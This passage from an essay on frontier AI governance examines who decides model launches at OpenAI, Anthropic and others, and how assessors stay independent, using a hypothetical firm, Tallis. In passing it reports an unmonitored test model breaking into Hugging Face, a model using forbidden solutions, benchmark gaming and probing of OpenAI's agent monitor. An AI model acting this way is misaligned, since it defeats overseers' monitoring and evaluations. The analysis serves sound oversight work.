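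The record therefore suggests that leadership decides whether to launch and the committee can overrule a decision to launch. The committee apparently cannot order a release that leadership has refused, since nothing in the Delaware commitments gives it that power. It is unclear whether anyone has to tell the committee about a launch in time for it to object. The 2024 promise of briefings implies that someone does, because the committee cannot delay a launch that has already happened, but none of these texts sets a deadline.

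The newer framework makes the decision-maker even harder to identify. Under it, a model whose residual risk is acceptable "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, but OpenAI does not say who approves it. The framework gives the board of the company's Irish subsidiary oversight for European purposes. It also sets a much lower threshold for serious harm. A single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage counts, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore pose a serious risk under the newer framework but fall below the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

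### Where the benefits come in

Neither version of the Preparedness Framework requires anyone to weigh a model's benefits against its risk. Leadership's decision is "informed by" the advisory group's recommendations, and the rules do not list what else it may consider. The introduction mentions unlocking the benefits of AI, so leadership presumably considers them at this last step. If so, it is responsible for the risk-benefit decision but does not have to put it in writing. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but does not say that this will include the benefits.

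Before the final decision, the advisory group is supposed to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. A safeguard that delays a launch is disruptive, so members have to consider the launch while judging the safeguards. This instruction is mild, and it is sensible when choosing between two equally effective measures. But it gives the group some responsibility for risk management, so its recommendation is not purely an estimate of risk.

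The group must also consider what other companies have released. Suppose a competitor's model already creates a 2% chance of a disaster each year, and a second model would raise the total to 2.1%. The second model might have added a full percentage point if it had come first, but most of the people who would misuse it already have the competitor's. Estimating the 0.1-point increase is risk assessment, while deciding that a company should answer only for that increase is a policy choice that favors whichever company releases second.

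OpenAI limits its use of this argument. It may relax its safeguards in response to another developer's model only if it can rigorously confirm what that developer has done and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's. These conditions would prevent a simple race to the bottom, but OpenAI itself still decides whether it has met them.

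The October 2025 commitments introduced the only explicit rule about which benefits count. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most work) benefits all of humanity. At Tallis, a rule like this would have excluded the $40 million but probably not the drug research, since new drugs benefit humanity. The 1970s law on food additives worked similarly.

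Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. A forum post, *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, quotes the rule and adds that it covers everything the Safety and Security Committee does. It seems less certain that the rule covers the person who makes the initial decision, because the Delaware summary applies it to directors, and an executive who decides on a launch is not necessarily acting as a director.

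The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a director who wants the revenue from a launch does not have to say so. She can argue that delay deprives patients of a useful tool, or that the mission needs money for research, and she may believe both.

### Who does the assessing now

The Preparedness team did the testing under the 2023 beta. The 2025 decision rules did not name the Head of Preparedness, but OpenAI kept the position. In February 2026 it filled the role with Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

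In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report and added that no single team now had an overview of the work. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the statement. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

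The two sides agree that different people lead the work on different dangers, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. If the leads work in safety teams under Jain, they are as separate from the launch as before, and she can combine their findings. If some of them work in teams that also build or sell models, the company has given up part of the separation between reporting lines. Either arrangement would comply with the 2025 framework, which didn't specify which team should assess the risks.

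On August 18, the day of the denial, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported two causes. An upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do. This was a failure of assessment, and dividing authority would not have corrected it unless someone involved had doubted the estimate.

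OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. On September 1, however, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold and linked to the existing framework. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no replacement among its posts from October 7 to November 9, 2026. Throughout the autumn, the company therefore seems to have applied rules that it had already described as out of date.

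OpenAI's documents also differ on who would approve a new version of its framework. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides. In 2024 the company had said that the board committee would approve a planned framework covering all its model launches. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, material changes to that document go to the committee "for oversight". If leadership makes the final decision, it both sets the safety standard and decides whether a model meets it.

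In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 18, 2026, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 rules, the group must review the reports for every release that the framework covers. The post deals with a model's whole life from training onwards, so the phrase may refer to smaller decisions that never required the group's review. It may also describe a looser practice. A blog post does not amend the framework, but an outsider cannot tell from these texts whether the group still reviews every covered release. That same week, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

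### How other companies have drawn the line

Other developers divided the work differently in the frameworks they published in 2024 and 2025, some of which they have since revised. In the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the decision-makers were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job was to make the policy work. Before acting on a decision to deploy, they had to share it and the supporting evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Under such a rule, the Tallis board committee would have heard about the launch beforehand. Anthropic has since moved to a third version, built around documents called Risk Reports.

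Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, staff who recommended releasing a model had to argue that its benefits outweighed the remaining risk, and executive officers or their delegates then decided. This puts the comparison in writing, but the decision-makers get the risk estimate from people who have argued that the risk is worth taking. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a leadership team approved releases after reviewing the remaining risk, and Meta said it would consider benefits as well as risks.

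Some companies gave the job to a committee. Google DeepMind had internal councils approve its plans for models that reached dangerous levels of ability, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, set up a Frontier AI Governance Board. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead said in a draft that it intended to name a risk owner for each major risk.

A framework can set up a risk committee without making any individual responsible for a risk. In a December 2025 study, outside graders gave one company's framework 90% for having a risk committee and 0% for naming risk owners. Such scores measure only what a company has written down. A company may have a manager who everyone knows is responsible for biological risk even if its framework is poor, or it may ignore an excellent framework. But outsiders usually have only the document, and if it scores 0% for naming risk owners, they can't use it to find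 out whom to ask.

### How far this resembles the 1983 distinction

OpenAI clearly separates the people who run the tests from those who decide on the release, with an advisory group between the testers and the chief executive. The reporting lines are less clearly separated, because the chief executive or a delegate appoints the group, chooses its chair and receives its advice. The National Research Council would not have objected to the group merely for being internal, but the group does not replace the independent reviewers that the Council wanted. It may ask for outside opinions but does not have to.

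The companies only partly separate the concepts of estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. The Capabilities Report resembles hazard identification, because it covers what a model could do, and the Safeguards Report ends with an estimate of residual risk, much as risk characterisation does. But when the advisory group finds that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it estimates the remaining risk and declares it acceptable in the same sentence. An agency following the 1983 report would have written down its estimate before deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Microsoft's 2025 text departed further from the 1983 model, because its recommendation also included the benefits.

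OpenAI has something like the inference guidelines that the National Research Council wanted. It treats the result of a capability test as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of a model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Both policies are cautious, but the second is more a description of past practice than a binding rule, and the company can change either one without asking anyone outside it.

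The similarity is weakest on accountability. The 1983 committee wanted agencies to answer their reviewers in public. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluations and its reasons for a release, but not the advisory group's recommendation. If the chief executive overruled the group, the public might never learn of it. OpenAI's nearest equivalents of Congress and the courts are the nonprofit's board and the attorneys general. The Delaware commitments entitle the attorney general to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but they do not mention notice of a launch that the company's advisers opposed.

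## Deciding which judgments belong to the assessors

One way to keep estimates apart from decisions would be to have assessors state only facts and leave all value judgments (judgments about how much an outcome matters) to the decision owner. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists can work this way. It is difficult because anyone who declares something established has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

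### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. The more serious a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence must be. We need to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the claim that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not demanded a higher one.

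The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. The Tallis assessors take this risk whenever they write that a model has or has not crossed a threshold.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should assign probabilities and leave decisions to whoever has to act. In his example, tests on a sample give some probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but too low for vaccinating children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, so a scientist who accepts it cannot know which mistake to guard against.

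The same is true of an AI model. Tallis might let its own engineers use Tallis 4, sell it to a few vetted hospitals, open it to everyone, or publish the model's files so that anyone can run a copy. The company can end the hospitals' access in an afternoon but can never recall published files, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" cannot suit all four actions.

### The cut-off in numbers

Jeffrey used a standard rule for rational choice, which is to take the action with the greater expected value. Applying this rule to a release requires the probability *p* that the model has a dangerous ability, the loss *L* from releasing it if it does, and the benefit *B* lost by withholding it if it does not.

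Releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Withholding is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If *L* is 99 times *B*, the cut-off is 1/100, or 1%. If *L* is 9 times *B*, it is 1/10, or 10%.

Suppose the Tallis assessors put *p* at 4%. Releasing and withholding the model then have equal expected losses when *L* is 24 times *B*, because 96% divided by 4% is 24. Someone who thinks *L* is 99 times *B* should therefore withhold the model, and someone who thinks it is 9 times *B* should release it. If the launch depends on the assessors' verdict and they report only "threshold reached", they are in effect assuming that a wrong release is more than 24 times as bad as a wrong delay. If they report "not reached", they are assuming that it is less than 24 times as bad.

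Tallis's finance staff estimate that a month's delay would cost $40 million (*B*), so the cut-off for *L* is 24 times that, or $960 million. Suppose a model with the dangerous ability would have a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to a disaster costing $100 billion. *L* is then $1 billion, and Tallis should withhold the model. If the chance is 1 in 200, *L* is $500 million, and Tallis should release it. Nobody on the safety team can measure the difference between those two chances. Counting the delayed drug research would raise both *B* and the cut-off.

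The formula is crude because it treats the ability as all or nothing, allows only two actions, and adds the company's gains to outsiders' losses as if both fell to the same people. But it does show that a verdict of "not reached" leaves out the 4% figure, which the chief executive would need to apply a ratio of her own choosing and could not work out from the verdict.

### How far reporting probabilities helps

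Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgment. But reporting a probability doesn't seem to require that acceptance, because a person can be 4% confident of something without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. Still, someone has to decide when to stop testing and report the estimate. If another month of work might have raised it from 4% to 8%, deciding to stop was a choice about which error to risk.

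Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a better reply to Jeffrey, arguing that scientists take inductive risks long before they report a conclusion, when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret the results. Her main example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals, where researchers have to choose how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals they will treat as real. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors. By the time an official receives the result, the researchers have made that trade-off, and the official usually cannot see it.

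A biology trial in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 involved the same choice. Anthropic asked 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology to design novel biological workflows, one group with the model and the other with only the internet. It had said beforehand that it would consider the threshold reached only if the difference between the groups was statistically significant and some participants fully succeeded. With so few people, a real difference can easily fall short of significance, so the rule made missing a danger more likely than raising a false alarm. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the experts who judged the plans did not broadly consider any of them highly creative or likely to succeed.

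Like Hempel, Douglas holds that values are not evidence for or against a hypothesis and matter only in deciding which errors to risk. The $40 million gives Tallis a reason to worry about withholding a harmless model, but it is not evidence that the model is harmless. An assessor can therefore consider the consequences of errors without biasing the estimate, although telling in practice whether the estimate was biased requires a written record of the reasoning.

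The assessors may also have no single probability to report. Jeffrey acknowledged that, according to the leading school of statistics in his day, scientists often have no justification for any particular number. The Tallis team might believe the probability is "somewhere between 1% and 15%", but its form has boxes marked low, moderate and high. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers cannot avoid value judgments, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. An adviser who has to fit a vague belief into one of three boxes must decide whether it is worse to overstate the danger or to understate it.

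Jeffrey's proposal gives the decision owner the last value judgment, the choice of cut-off, but leaves the earlier ones with the assessors. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, a study of dioxin science, concluded that regulators cannot claim that risk assessment is value-free and must change their process to account for this.

### Where value judgments enter AI assessments

One such judgment is how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of low-level code. The best result was a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup takes a human expert about eight hours and a 300-fold one about forty. A team that had stopped at the standard scaffold would have reported that the model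 could do just under a day of expert work, when it could already do more than a working week's.

Assessors also have to decide what counts as a success. In two parts of a similar test, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions had forbidden. A strict marker would fail these solutions, but someone worried about what the model can do when it ignores instructions might count them. Anthropic judged that problems of this kind did not change its overall view of the model.

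Safety margins involve the same trade-off. In another trial, Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with a model's help. It then counted how many of 18 possible critical failures, or errors serious enough to spoil the work, each protocol contained. In earlier rounds, it had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. For Opus 4.6, after further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8, which it believed better reflected the obstacles people meet when carrying out a complex protocol in the physical world. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 failures, so neither threshold would have produced a warning. But if a future model's users average three failures, that result would trigger a warning under the old threshold and not under the new one. How often people can repair a protocol with three critical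 errors is a factual question, but deciding how sure to be before relaxing the rule requires a value judgment.

The trials also differed in length. Participants had two days with an older model, Opus 4, and averaged 8.4 failures. They averaged 6.6 in three days with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 in four days with Opus 4.5. Because failures fell as the time increased, we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the models. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of it.

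The wording of a conclusion can also contain an unstated cut-off. A cautious team can write that it "cannot rule out" almost any risk, even when a less cautious team would rule it out on the same evidence. OpenAI's standard for safeguards, that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, has no meaning until someone decides how much risk is tolerable. Someone also had to decide that the evidence was sufficient before the company announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

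### Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Under Anthropic's policy, a model would reach the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". One concern was that such a model could speed up AI development until the company could no longer assess or control the risks. Anthropic had built automated tests to show that a model was below this threshold, but Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of them for the results to be useful. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the threshold out, and the model scored 0.61.

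Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The company asked them whether improvements to scaffolding and tools were more than 50% likely to turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted those five. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic said that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic called the case for this conclusion more tenuous than for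 any previous model.

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many people would have to say yes. It broadly expected a model at the threshold to get "many" affirmative answers across most or all of its departments. It is unclear whether five of 16 counts as "many". A company very worried about missing the threshold could have set the limit at two.

Anthropic also used the survey in a risk report, where it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, reviewed that argument and objected to how Anthropic had presented the survey (METR, 2026). In an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR explained that one of the five had never directly answered the question in the follow-up. A more accurate summary would have been that fifteen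 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR's more serious objection was that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. Someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer, so all sixteen could have picked it even if the risk was not very low. By the formula above, 50% is the right cut-off only if *L* equals *B*, that is, if wrongly releasing a dangerous model is no worse than wrongly withholding a safe one. Presumably nobody at Anthropic believes that, but the answers cannot show whether the risk was below any stricter cut-off.

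Other features of the survey could have pushed the answers toward lower risk. Anthropic told staff at the start that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and it put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. It followed up with people whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who wrongly answered "unlikely" would have had less chance to correct it. METR saw only summaries of those conversations, but found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

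Choosing whom to survey was also a judgment. Anthropic had previously surveyed mostly heavy users of its models, and this time it deliberately included staff from general research and infrastructure. It recognised that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, and that people who rarely use a model know less about what it can do.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the months people had spent using Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but the survey was a weak reason for it.

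Declaring the threshold "not reached" also changed less than one might expect. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have needed a certain level of security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. It prepared a report of that kind anyway. This was sensible and fits Jeffrey's point about monkeys and children, because writing a report is a much smaller burden than withholding a model and so makes sense at a much lower probability.

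### Fixing the rules before the tests

In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable during planning, before it analyses specific risks. The 1983 committee's inference guidelines would similarly settle in advance how to handle gaps in evidence. The practical remedy for an AI company is to combine these approaches. The assessors draft the rules, since they know where the gaps will be, and the decision owner approves them before testing starts. The table shows how Tallis might divide the work.

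| Judgment | What the decision owner approves before testing | What the assessors report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to draw out abilities | Stop after two weeks without a higher score | Time spent, tools tried and whether scores were still rising |
| Successes that break the test's rules | Count them as successes | The score with and without them |
| Short trials | Assume that they understate the danger | The estimate with and without this assumption |
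| Acceptable probability | 1% for public release, 10% for vetted hospitals | A best estimate and a range, with no verdict |
| Disagreement | Dissent reaches the decision owner unedited | Who disagrees, by how much and why |

Suppose the team then reports a best estimate of 4%, with a range from 1% to 12%. Seven of the nine assessors accept it, while two would say 10% because the volunteers had only two days. Under the approved rules, Tallis would not release the model to the public but could offer it to the hospitals. If the chief executive cares only about expected cost, she needs just the best estimate. She can use the range and the dissent to judge whether more testing might change her mind, which it might here because 12% is above the limit for hospitals.

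She would also have to answer for the ratio. By approving a 1% threshold for public release, she has judged a wrong release to be 99 times as bad as a wrong delay, and anyone who disagrees with that ratio can argue with her. The assessors never have to weigh the $40 million, and they cannot quietly choose a ratio for her.

She could still choose lax rules to get the launch she wants. Setting them before the results come in makes this harder, but she may already have a good idea of what the model can do. Writing one set of rules for several models and showing it to the board would be safer. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) found that developers' frameworks often leave the reasons for their thresholds implicit. It recommends that developers justify these criteria, explain how they treat uncertainty and record how they handled insufficient evidence.

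No list of rules will cover everything. When the rules don't settle how to interpret a strange result, the assessor can note the choice they made, say whether it raises or lowers the estimate, and take it to the decision owner if it could change the outcome.

### When the rules go out of date

One objection to fixed rules is that they soon stop fitting new models, and Anthropic's experience supports this. By the time of Opus 4.6, its automated tests of research ability had nearly stopped being informative. The model also solved almost all of a standard set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking ability. Assessors who only followed the existing rules could have spent weeks on uninformative tests. International standards would not help much, since the bodies that write them typically review them every few years.

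But a company can fix its rules for one model and change them for the next. Ziosi and colleagues recommend setting clear criteria for when to update a risk management system, and an obvious criterion would be a model reaching the top of a test. If a rule turns out to be wrong halfway through testing, the assessors can propose a new one, give their reasons and report the result under both rules. Anthropic came close to this in the virus trial by publishing both the old and the new figure, so outsiders can see that the change made no difference for Opus 4.6.

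A company can also decide in advance what to do when a test stops working. It could assume that the model has the ability until new evidence shows otherwise, which is cautious but would hold back many harmless models if the test was too easy. Or it could keep a second method ready. Before sending out its survey, Anthropic could have settled the question, the sample and the number of yes answers that would prevent a rule-out. It would then have had to apply that threshold to the five yes answers out of 16, or explain in writing why it had changed its mind.

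## Protecting the assessors' independence

Having the decision owner approve the rules before testing begins limits how anyone can change the result afterwards. But the rules do not determine who hires the assessors, how much time they get, or who edits their reports. Someone who wants a model launched can influence an assessment through any of these without asking for a lower rating, and may not think of it as influence.

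### How the wish to release reaches the assessors

Suppose the head of product at Tallis decides on promotions in the safety team. The assessors would know without being told that a rating of "high" would annoy him. One safeguard is to have someone with no stake in a launch, such as a board committee, decide on their hiring, pay and dismissal. If the safeguard fails, the pattern of departures will probably show it. One departure means little, but if the people who gave the highest risk estimates keep moving to other jobs and their colleagues don't, the committee is not protecting them.

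In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals made people more guarded whatever their cause, and an independent review could at least have shown the remaining staff whether they had anything to fear.

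Deadlines put less visible pressure on assessors. Everyone on the Tallis team knew the launch date, so nobody proposed a test that would take six weeks. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that when OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face break-in, it first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The researchers had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

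The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, which leaves the timing to the developer. A firmer rule would set a minimum testing period that starts when the assessors receive the version the developer intends to release. If that version arrived a week late, the launch would move back a week.

Which version of a model the assessors receive also matters. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved partway through development) and the final candidates for launch. If a company shared only early checkpoints, it could advertise outside testing even though no outsider had tested the version it released.

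Assessors also need computing power, which the company could otherwise use to train models or serve customers. OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety research team there, indicated after leaving in 2024 that the team had not received what the company promised, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then reaffirmed the pledge. Leike's team did research rather than rate models for release. A shortage would affect assessors' results more predictably, because testers who stop early usually find less, which makes the model look safer. A company can guard against this by giving assessors a yearly computing budget that they can spend without approval from anyone responsible for a product. The budget is not working if the assessors' report calls a test "out of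 scope" but their emails show that they asked for the computing power to run it.

A developer that knows the test questions can train a model to do well on them, perhaps without meaning to. If a model refuses 98% of the dangerous requests in a familiar test but only 80% of those in a new one of similar difficulty, it has probably been trained to do well on the familiar test. Evaluators can prevent this by hiding the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AILuminate, a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, which keeps sets of prompts in reserve so that it can rotate them. Three Google DeepMind employees wrote that in such testing "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

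Keeping the questions hidden does not help if the company has chosen the wrong subject to test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to define their own measures and criteria and to adjust the scope as problems emerge. Several of them work for organisations that would do the auditing and so have an interest in the proposal, but this part of it seems right regardless.

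Editing can change an assessment without changing any of its facts, as when the Tallis advisers moved "low confidence" to an annex. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety") reports, citing Reuters, that OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions.

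That statement covers deletions but not changes of tone. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and would send boards the full text even when the public gets a shortened one. I'd also send boards the assessors' first draft, so that if the wording became milder while the evidence stayed the same, a board member could ask who changed it.

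The last of these pressures is the assessors' own financial stake in the company. An assessor with $2 million in company shares loses $100,000 if a delayed launch lowers the price by 5%. Anthropic requires its outside evaluators to be independent of it, for instance by holding no shares and taking no funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. This is harder to require of employees, because technology companies often pay them partly in shares. A company could pay its assessors cash instead of shares of equal value, or at least show the board a record of what they hold, so that it knows how much each assessor stands to gain from a launch.

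Conditions attached to shares can matter as much as the amount. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports Altman's statement that in May 2024 OpenAI removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted. Someone who could lose their savings by speaking has a reason to keep quiet even after leaving. An outside assessor who hopes to work for the company has a similar reason, even without owning shares, which is why Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between assessors and AI companies in either direction.

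### What pollution audits and banks can show

The best evidence that such pressures matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system. According to 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, the researchers put 233 of the 473 eligible plants in Ahmedabad and Surat into the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

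Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Independent agencies then repeated the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that exceeded the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

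The trial is strong evidence about cause, because chance decided which plants got the new system. But it can't show which part of the system caused the effect, since the plants got random assignment, central payment and repeat visits together. An AI company that copied only the central payment might leave out the part that mattered.

Repeat visits would also be harder to copy in AI assessment. A second team can measure how much dust a factory chimney emits, but nobody can measure the true probability that Tallis 4 will help someone build a weapon. A second team could still rerun a random tenth of the assessors' tests to check the reported scores. This would catch invented scores and careless testing, but not badly chosen tests.

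Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. But a board can start looking immediately for the pattern of readings just under the limit. If a company's models keep scoring slightly below its thresholds, somebody should ask how many times the team ran each test. With only a few major models a year, though, such a pattern would take a long time to become convincing.

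The Gujarat auditors were outsiders, and the closest evidence on risk staff inside a company comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) collected data by hand on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organised their risk management, and built an index of how strong and independent the risk staff were. Banks that scored high in 2006, before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. In a later version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) also found that those banks had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk (less exposure to extreme losses) in the next.

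Banks chose their own risk departments, so a cautious bank might have both hired powerful risk officers and made safer loans. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which rules out fixed differences between banks as an explanation. They also allowed for a bank's risk affecting its controls as well as the reverse. But they could not rule out every change in a bank's caution over time. A board that becomes more cautious may strengthen the risk department and cut risky lending in the same year, which would make the department appear responsible for the cut.

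For an AI company, a bigger limitation is that the index measures strength and independence together. The safer banks may have been safer more because their risk officers had influence than because those officers were separate from the traders. If so, an AI company would gain little by separating its assessors from the product teams without giving them influence. Banks also count their losses every quarter, and much of the money is their own. An AI company could run a large risk for years without recording a loss, and if a disaster happened, other people would bear most of the harm.

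### What assessors lose at a distance

Independent assessors still need to be close to what they assess. The auditors in Gujarat had to get close to a chimney to measure its emissions, but the trial changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work.

Assessors who work separately from decision-makers may answer the right questions too late, or answer questions the decision-makers didn't ask. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a research institute separate from the US workplace safety regulator, often did the latter in the 1970s.

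In AI, assessors who keep their distance from developers also get less information. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents internally, and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updates* page lists the work under October 22, 2026. OpenAI's customers could not have done this, because they never see that system. METR also had non-public material from Anthropic when it judged in May that the company's report on automated research did not adequately support the report's conclusion. That review also gives reason to doubt that close contact always makes assessors timid.

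Assessors need some information that is not in any document. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, an engineer may know of a test that is missing from the list an outside assessor uses to request results.

Companies have a fair reason to limit this access, since an assessor who learns how one developer trains its models could carry that knowledge to another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But precautions can fail. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

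The same reasoning applies to staff. The Tallis assessors should probably sit in on the engineers' meetings, see the training records and socialize freely with colleagues, while the board committee sets their pay. If the company instead moves them to another building and lets the head of product decide their promotions, they will have less information and still be under pressure to please the head of product.

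### The embedded assessors of autumn 2026

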